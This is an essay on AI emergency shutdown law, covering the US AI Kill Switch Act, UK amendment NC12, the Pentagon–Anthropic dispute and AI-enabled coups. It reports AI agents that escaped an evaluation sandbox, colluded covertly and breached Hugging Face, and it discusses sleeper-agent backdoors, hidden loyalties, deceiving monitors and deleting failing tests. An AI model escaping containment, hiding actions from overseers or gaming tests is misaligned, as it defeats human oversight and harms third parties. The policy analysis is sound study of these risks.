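Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems and let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have the switch. That figure does not measure how many voters would trust an official to order its use.

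The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the version on Lieu's website, covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Its duties fall on a company that operates such a system, offers it to others as a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

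These thresholds spare small firms, but they are based on money rather than danger, so a start-up that had trained a very capable model with investors' money and had not yet sold anything would fall outside them. The secretary could close that gap, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. This also means that the secretary, who issues the orders, helps decide which companies must obey them.

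An order requires a "covered incident", and the bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
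- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Examples of the last kind include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. None of the four kinds counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

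The secretary must find that an incident has already occurred, so strong evidence that one is coming is not enough. But three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. A system that hid its actions from a monitor, for example, could justify an order before anyone was hurt. This makes the trigger much more useful against a fast threat than Ackerman's, which requires an actual attack.

However, the definition is very loose. If a coding assistant deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work, a literal reader could call this a loss-of-control scenario, because nobody intended that goal. The main protection against such a reading is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

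### From the order to the appeal

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither would have to agree, and no independent technical body would have to confirm the finding. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that officials could not shut a system down themselves and would have no direct access to a developer's servers, so the company would carry out the order.

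An order could require the company to stop the model from answering, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The secretary must also consider making companies prepare milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to an earlier version. This part of the bill is well designed, because officials who can slow a model for a day while experts check the evidence don't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting the system down.

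After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials would verify compliance by audit or inspection. The preserved records would help a court or inquiry judge later whether the danger was real.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused, so it could fail without anyone having read it. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, though judges could use their general powers to suspend the order while they consider the case.

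The fine for disobeying an emergency order could be up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, $20 million is about 15% of a day's revenue, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it switch off its main product. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill contains no sunset clause for these orders and no conditions for lifting them, so an order could last for years without anyone having to renew it. Even the National Emergencies Act requires a president to publish a notice every year to keep an emergency in force. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

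Two other provisions are poorly suited to an emergency. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but the secretary may not know about the incident until the company reports it. And a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this provision would let a company avoid any penalty for an off switch that failed in a crisis if it repaired the switch four weeks later.

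Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before this Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu's chances would probably be better in the next Congress, since he joins the leadership of a new Democratic House majority.

### The British amendment

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the government in 2025 to prepare legal powers for AI emergencies. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed such a power in amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment, including the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter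 AI laws, also backed it.

The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have allowed regulations to give the secretary of state a shutdown power. Both the power and its details would have depended on those later regulations.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of a relevant computer network had been compromised, that an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or critical infrastructure, significant damage to the country's defence, security or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

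The UK trigger sets a stricter test of danger than the American one. A system that deceived its monitors without compromising any network would not meet it. But the UK trigger applies whether the AI acted autonomously or under a human attacker's direction, while most of the American definition concerns systems that do something nobody intended.

Sobel's amendment is also much better on preparation and recovery. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before a data centre could restart, it would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

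Within seven days of a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report explaining the reasons for it and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. But Parliament would not have to vote, and the shutdown would not expire if members disagreed with the reasons.

If an operator broke the rules, or seemed about to, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, vary or cancel the officials' action and order compensation. The amendment gives this right only against forcible action, but an operator could challenge the minister's original direction by ordinary judicial review.

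| Question | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of state |
| Whom does it bind? | Companies with a system costing over $100 million in computing and earning at least $500 million a year | Data centre operators |
| What must have happened? | A covered incident outside testing | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
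| What can the order require? | Anything proportionate, from throttling to shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a data centre |
| Who carries it out? | The company | The operator, or officials if it breaks the rules |
| When does the legislature hear? | No deadline | Within seven days |
| Who reviews it? | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | High Court |
| When does it expire? | No date | No date |
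| Are drills compulsory? | No | Yes |
| What must happen before a restart? | Nothing specified | Incident report and preventive measures |

### The refusal in September and a different clause in October

The Commons passed the bill without Sobel's amendment on 16 June, and the bill moved to the House of Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power. He described it as a last resort that would "halt a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

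The UK government rejected the call for a "kill switch" on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) reports its statement that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government preferred to make companies responsible for the safety of their products and to rely on its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. It was still considering further targeted measures.

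On 12 October UK ministers announced that they would explore strengthening the bill, and that officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. They also wanted to learn from near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details to follow in later regulations.

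Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require tests of their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. For example, if a British energy company used an American model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill. Smith also objects, fairly for a power this wide, that Parliament had little time to examine the clause.

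The October clause is mainly about finding out what a model can do. That would help a minister judge an alarm, but the minister would still need a power to act on it. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill is at report stage in the Lords, which Smith calls the last substantive stage for amendments. The Commons must also agree to anything the Lords add.

### Would either power have covered the Hugging Face attack?

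On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during one of its own security evaluations, two of its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), they combined several software flaws to get out of OpenAI's research environment and into a Hugging Face database that held solutions to the test.

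OpenAI had set up about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents found a way to use a message board to exchange some 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

Lieu's office says the AI Kill Switch Act addresses this incident, but the incident did not inspire the bill's text. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

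The American bill's exclusion for testing is the main difficulty. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during an evaluation, and that OpenAI said the evaluation prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation". OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test.

The exclusion probably stopped applying when the agents reached Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's live servers are not one. The exclusion is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely, and a test is no longer safe once the agents have escaped. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so a court could rule either way.

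The secretary would also have to show that the incident was one of the four kinds. No one died, and the secretary might struggle to prove $100 million of damage. But the agents appear to have pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, which would make the incident a loss-of-control scenario. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes that the goal was unintended. He told Reason, for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had told the agents to find and exploit flaws, but surely not at a company outside the test.

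Whether the bill covers unreleased models is also unclear. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, but the text applies this condition to the company rather than to each system. OpenAI would qualify through its older products, and the secretary could then argue that its unreleased models were covered too.

Even on the broadest reading, an order would have come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI's August report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. During the attack, nobody in government knew which company to call. An order could still have preserved the records and prevented a second attack. Stopping an attack this fast would require a shutdown switch that the developer's own monitoring can trigger.

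The British amendment fits the incident much less well. It defines "used or deployed" as available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to operators of essential services. As far as anyone has reported, the unreleased model was not available to either group. GPT-5.6 Sol might qualify, but Hugging Face is an American company, and taking the solutions to a test did not pose a catastrophic risk to Britain.

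The definition also undermines one of the amendment's stated purposes. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But a model still under development is probably not available to the public, so the minister could not use the power, however dangerous the model was. A lawyer could argue that the bill makes large data centres an essential service, so a model running in one is available to its operator, but that is a strained argument to rely on in an emergency.

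Both drafts need a broader rule on testing, because agents have escaped from tests at more than one company. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that agents escaped from tests and breached other companies. One added sentence would fix most of the problem in the American bill by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. The British definition would have to include models that a developer runs only for itself.

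Lieu's office also presents the bill as a remedy for the June shutdown, when the government "had to awkwardly use an export law", but the text may fall short here too. A person who tricks a model into writing code for a cyberattack is directing it, so the model isn't necessarily pursuing a goal of its own. Unless the attack did enough damage to qualify, there might be no covered incident for the secretary to act on, and the government might turn to export law again.

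### Shutdown powers in other countries

The American and British drafts are two of many legal instruments that bear on halting AI. Perez's *The Law of Stop* surveys forty. Some countries' general AI laws already include a power to halt AI systems, though mostly as part of ordinary product regulation.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power concerns the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep running it elsewhere. The Act also largely leaves out research and testing before a model goes on the market, a gap similar to the American bill's.

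South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. This is limited as an emergency power, because a company could obey every rule and still have a dangerous system. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, comes closer to an emergency power because it lets the authorities require a system's suspension, recall or reassessment when a serious incident occurs.

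### Models that run abroad or in copies

The British government's objection about foreign models is true but limited. Smith points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models because it has no developer of general-purpose models of its own. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to vetted American organisations and withheld it from the British testing institute. Ministers would find it hard to judge a warning about a model their own experts had never examined.

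But Sobel's amendment was about AI running in Britain, and the government's answer doesn't address that case. If an AI system in a data centre near London were attacking hospitals, ministers would need to be able to stop it, even if they couldn't stop the same attack when it was run from Virginia. Miotti argues that a country isn't sovereign if it can't "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil. The power would help only in a minority of cases, so expectations should be low, but it would still be worth having.

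An American order would reach much further than a British one because so many leading developers are American. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, they became unavailable worldwide within hours. The bill has no nationality test, so it could in principle apply to a Chinese developer with enough revenue, but a fine would be hard to enforce against a company with no American staff or assets.

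If a thief or the AI system itself has copied a model's weights to other machines, the developer cannot shut down those copies. The same is true of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. The American bill counts unauthorised access to the weights as an incident, but the order binds only the company.

A power over data centres would reach any AI system running inside them, but it would miss many smaller sites. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the bill's size thresholds as one megawatt for most data centres and ten megawatts for those that serve only their owner. A server with eight leading AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts. One or a few such servers can run a very large model, and dozens would fit in a building just under the lower threshold. Sobel's definition might exclude a rogue copy even in a large data centre, because the copy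 would not be "available" to the public.

Copies of a model need specialised chips, which limits where they can run, and officials could ask cloud companies to look for them. But officials can't count on finding them all. An off switch is therefore most valuable before the weights leave the developer's control, which is a good argument for a trigger like the American one that doesn't require deaths or damage first.

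### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown may also hurt people who rely on the system. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that stopping them all because one agent misbehaves would do more harm than the agent. He would rather companies were able to revoke a single agent's access to a particular system. He also notes that several of this year's incidents came from badly configured tests, which no emergency power would have prevented.

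He is right about prevention and that a narrow measure is better when it works. But a shutdown power is for cases where prevention has failed and the operator may not know which access to revoke. The article also cites EU law as an approach with no "red button", but Article 93 of that law lets the Commission seek a model's withdrawal.

The objection is weak against the American bill, which allows milder steps and requires the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It is stronger against Sobel's amendment, which would let the minister shut down a single AI system or a whole data centre but mentions nothing milder, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability. Closing a data centre would stop every unrelated service in the building, perhaps including a hospital's records system. The drills would help a little by showing in advance which services would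 fail.

A shutdown also becomes harder to order as more services depend on the AI system. If power grids and payment systems came to rely on one model, officials might hesitate for days over an order that would have been easy a year earlier. Companies would therefore need to keep an older version or backup system working, which costs money even if no emergency comes.

### Who might misuse the switch

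Thierer thinks the American power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an attack. The bill's text gives this some support. Its definition of loss of control is loose enough to cover an ordinary fault. An emergency order can also require a company to suspend particular users whom the secretary has identified as a risk for breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a real but minor incident, a secretary might use this power against a newspaper or an opposition campaign. The order would have to be proportionate, but only a court could enforce that, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

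Foreign customers also worry about losing access to American technology. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that relying on foreign technology gives other governments "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. ITPro also cites a Proton survey in which 74% of respondents feared losing access to services. Both companies sell alternatives to the big American providers, so they benefit from this fear, but the June shutdown showed that the risk is real. A British hospital could lose access to a model overnight, and the American bill would give it no right to petition against the shutdown order.

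The bill's supporters can reply that the government has already acted without such a law. In its June order, the Commerce Department named no incident and gave no conditions for restoring access, and no court ruled on the order. The bill would at least require a specific finding, a report to Congress and a clear route to court. But it would leave export law in place, so an official could still try to use that law to avoid these requirements.

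Congress could remove much of the risk of misuse without slowing the first order. It could copy the seven-day report and the restart process from Sobel's amendment, and add a sunset clause of about two weeks. To keep a model offline longer than that, the secretary would have to persuade someone outside the department that the danger was real.

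## Emergency powers when AI systems carry out the orders

Leaders who abuse emergency powers have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people may refuse. If a government uses AI systems to carry out its emergency orders, that could remove this limit, which constitutions rarely mention. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI would let a small group, or even one person, seize power without that cooperation, including in an established democracy.

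### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

To seize power by decree today, a president needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to make arrests and clerks to freeze accounts. Any of them can stall, as some officers did when South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024.

Suppose an unlawful order must pass through 20 officials, any of whom can stop it by refusing, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If they are replaced by 20 copies of one AI system that also has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 comply is about 90%, because the copies in effect make a single decision. These numbers are invented. The true gap is smaller because real officials watch what their colleagues do, though copies of a model are still much more alike than people are.

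The next premise, that AI systems could do these people's work, is mostly a forecast. AI agents already do a good deal of office work, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but no army can hold a city with machines alone. But a plotter might not need to replace everyone. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, provided the rest of the army stayed out.

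The AI systems that replace soldiers would also have to be loyal to the leader. Soldiers can swear an oath to a constitution, whereas an AI system's behaviour depends on whoever controls its training and instructions. There is no public evidence that any government has built AI systems loyal to one person, but competition with rival armies could lead a government to deploy such systems before anyone has settled whose orders they should refuse.

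Loyalty could also be hidden. Someone at an AI company might train a system to pass every test and secretly serve them later, and if that system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Laboratory evidence supports part of this. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This behaviour is much simpler than working secretly for one person for years, and nobody has reported a real case of a system doing that.

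Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The restricted release of Mythos 5 and the government's voluntary early access to new models are already mild versions of this. Both have good safety reasons, and the government's lead is short, at most 30 days. We can only forecast whether a lead could become large enough for a few people to take over a country.

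An emergency would give a president a pretext to have AI systems replace the people who carry out his orders. If he proposed replacing half the police with AI systems in a calm year, he would face months of hearings. After a terrible attack, he could do it by decree, keep the details secret and skip much of the testing. The change would also be hard to reverse, because the officers he dismissed would still be gone after a sunset clause ended the decree.

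Sceptics reasonably reply that human cooperation has a poor record as a safeguard, since most German police and civil servants carried out their orders in 1933. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than an official afraid of being fired. A plotter would also still need engineers, chip suppliers and power stations for many years, though the people involved might not know about the plot.

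The plotter might not stay in control either. A comment on the *AI-enabled coups* discussion page on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that he would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and could not easily use people to keep them in check. This would make it easier for the systems to take power for themselves. That risk should deter a careful leader, but it makes a reckless leader's attempt even more dangerous.

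### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments buy most of their advanced AI from private companies, so a supplier might limit executive power by forbidding certain uses. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether this works.

The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

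On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

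The Pentagon's main argument is that a company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, testified that its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later confirmed that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

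Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon is right that a phone call to a company is a bad way to settle an urgent military question. Nobody elected the company's executives, and a company may change its limits when it changes owners or needs money. The argument is weaker against limits that both sides knew in advance, because those need not cause delay. The Pentagon had also worked under Anthropic's limits for some time, and had given the company a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force.

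Anthropic could do little to enforce its limits, which Lin found were purely contractual. The company could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model on the Pentagon's systems. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. If officials had broken the terms, the company might never have found out.

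Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and in January he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". A supplier that withholds its product therefore can't do much to limit an executive who can buy a similar one elsewhere.

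### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation, along with the wider ban on business with contractors. She held that the government had punished the company for its criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, partly because on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a contract, "we are very close here".

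The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

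The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a financial loss to one company against interfering with military purchasing "during an active military conflict". A supplier that resists an executive in a real emergency should expect courts to treat it similarly.

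Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

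The court had not decided by late November. In the meantime, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

A legislature could require AI systems to refuse illegal orders instead of leaving that decision to each supplier. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users but refuse to break the law for them, in contrast to "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes on request. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments entrust an agent with government power, they should verify that it will obey the law even when someone instructs it not to.

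This proposal addresses much of the Pentagon's complaint, because the legislature would set the limits and the system would carry out any lawful order. But it is still only a proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article "only a first step", and a workshop report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describes such systems as "plausibly desirable".

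Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks law-following AI is legally workable but doubts that it is technically workable. Experiments have found AI agents deceiving people and ignoring prohibitions, so an agent might obey the law during tests and stop when nobody is watching. She proposes new tests for this and continued monitoring after deployment. A government could also retrain the system to stop refusing illegal orders, or buy one that never refused them.

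Even an AI system that followed the law perfectly would not stop a leader who changed the law first. A system that simply followed statutes would probably have carried out most orders given under Germany's Enabling Act or Hungary's Act XII. It would be most useful against a leader who is in a hurry and gives an order that no law permits.

### Approvals, records and shared access

Requiring several people to approve a sensitive use of an AI system would restore some of the need for cooperation that AI removes. The system would act only after receiving enough digital signatures. The signatories should come from different institutions, because five people whom the president can dismiss provide little more protection than one.

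The signatories also have to be reachable. Suppose there are five, each with a 90% chance of answering within the hour. The chance of reaching enough of them in that time is about 59% if all five must sign, but about 99% if any three are enough. An attack on the capital could cut off several at once, so they should live in different places and have deputies.

Tamper-evident logs would record who gave each order, what evidence the system had and what it did. In a common design, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks every code that follows. If a court and a legislative committee hold copies of the codes, they can detect a change without seeing the secret entries, which would stay sealed until a review begins. A log can't stop an order, and it misses anything officials arrange by phone, but it would give judges a record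 of what a leader knew at the time.

With shared access, the legislature and the courts would have AI systems about as capable as the executive's. A committee could then check a 300-page technical justification in an hour, or test a police AI system for hidden loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model could not control all of them.

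In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches. But that agency is part of the executive branch, and it suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using them. A legislature that wants AI to help it check the executive should sign its own contracts.

### A disputed decree with an hour to act

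Imagine a president declares an emergency at noon because intelligence officers expect terrorists to release an engineered virus in the capital at one o'clock. He orders an AI system that runs police operations to close the central railway station, cut off mobile phone service across the city, and send drones and robots to detain 60 people, two of them opposition legislators. The emergency statute covers "epidemics", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes an outbreak that hasn't started.

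The system should treat the three orders differently, under rules that the legislature wrote beforehand. If it obeyed every order until a court ruled, the president could detain the legislators who might vote to end the emergency. But thousands of people might catch the virus if it refused every order whose legality was in doubt while lawyers argued about the meaning of one word.

The system should close the station at once, because that does limited harm and is easy to reverse. The closure should end after a few hours unless someone with authority renews it. Cutting off phones might stop the attackers from coordinating, but it would also stop people from calling ambulances and legislators from arranging a vote, so that order should wait for three of the five signatures. The system should not detain the legislators without a judge's order, however urgent the president says it is. It could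 help police find any of the other 58 people whom ordinary law already lets them arrest.

A judge on call should settle the dispute over the statute for the first few days, and the legislature and a full court could then confirm or reverse her decision. The president shouldn't settle it, because he would be defining his own power, and neither should the AI system, because its reading of the statute would depend partly on how a company had trained it. American law similarly lets the attorney general approve an urgent wiretap of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but requires him to apply to a special court within seven days.

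If nobody can reach the judge or the signatories, the station stays closed and the phones stay on. If the attack is real and only a phone blackout would have stopped it, people will die because of this rule. The rule would do less harm if the president could still ask human engineers to cut the phones, knowing that he and they might have to answer for it later. That requires the government to still employ such people, so a legislature should set a minimum number of human police, soldiers and engineers before it lets AI systems take over the rest of the work.

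## Can law limit a leader in an existential crisis? The theorists' dispute

Legal theorists have argued for a century about whether law can still limit a leader when a country's survival is at stake, or whether governments must act outside the law in their worst crises. A president acts outside it if he asks engineers to cut off a city's phones without authority, knowing he may have to answer for it later. Most of the theorists had wars, revolutions and terrorism in mind. With an existential threat, the stakes can seem to outweigh any check, and a government that prevents the catastrophe may never be able to prove that it did.

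### Planning for a crisis that nobody foresees

Carl Schmitt, who helped defend the takeover of Prussia in court in 1932, opened *Political Theology* (1922) by claiming that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He argued that legal rules presuppose a normal situation. In his view, nobody can know in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or what will be needed to end it, so a constitution can't set limits on the response and can at most indicate who may act.

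Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of rivals the next year. That is a good reason to distrust his politics, but it doesn't refute his argument. The argument is most plausible for existential threats, since no drafter in 1949 could have written a sensible clause about runaway AI.

Schmitt's conclusion doesn't follow, because people who can't foresee a crisis can still decide in advance who declares it, how long the declaration lasts, and what nobody may do in any crisis, such as closing parliament. There is also some evidence that written rules restrain governments. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries whose constitutions lack emergency provisions declare emergencies more often than similar countries that have them.

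South Korea in 2024 is a hard case for Schmitt. President Yoon decided on the exception by declaring martial law on live television, but six hours later he had lost. A follower of Schmitt could reply that the soldiers and citizens were the true sovereign, since their choices settled the matter. But then the sovereign can be identified only after the crisis, so the theory can't help an officer decide during it whom to obey. The constitution did specify which Assembly vote would end martial law, and Schmitt was right only that somebody had to act on that text.

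The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), wanted to keep even dictatorship within the law. He studied the United States, Britain, France and the Weimar Republic, and concluded that democracies had repeatedly needed dictatorial methods to survive. The only legitimate purpose of these methods was to end the crisis and restore normal government. He set eleven tests for a "constitutional dictatorship":

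1. It is necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
2. Those who will hold the power do not decide to create it.
3. The government provides for its end from the start.
4. Every use of the power has a basis in law.
5. It alters rights and procedures no more than the crisis requires.
6. Its measures are temporary.
7. People from every group that supports the constitution help to run it.
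8. Officials answer afterwards for everything they did.
9. Those who hold the power do not decide when it ends.
10. It lasts no longer than the crisis.
11. Government then returns as nearly as possible to its earlier state.

The second test may matter most. Rossiter repeats the political scientist Carl Friedrich's suggestion that there might have been no crisis in 1933 if Franklin Roosevelt had been required to give his new powers to somebody else. But he excuses Abraham Lincoln, the greatest of his constitutional dictators, from the same test because Lincoln "had no alternative", a claim any ambitious president could make.

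The most serious objection is that the tests depend on a working legislature to apply them, and a would-be dictator has a strong reason to disable the legislature first. William Quirk, who wrote the introduction to a later edition, adds that most of the tests assume the crisis will end. He was writing in November 2001, when American officials were already saying the war on terrorism might go on indefinitely.

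Rossiter expected emergency powers to become the rule in the atomic age. In *Constitutional Dictatorship in the Atomic Age* (1949), he complained that Americans refused to contemplate atomic war or imagine how it would force them to live. He wanted to leave the president's inherent emergency power intact and have Congress vote immediately on any emergency the president declared.

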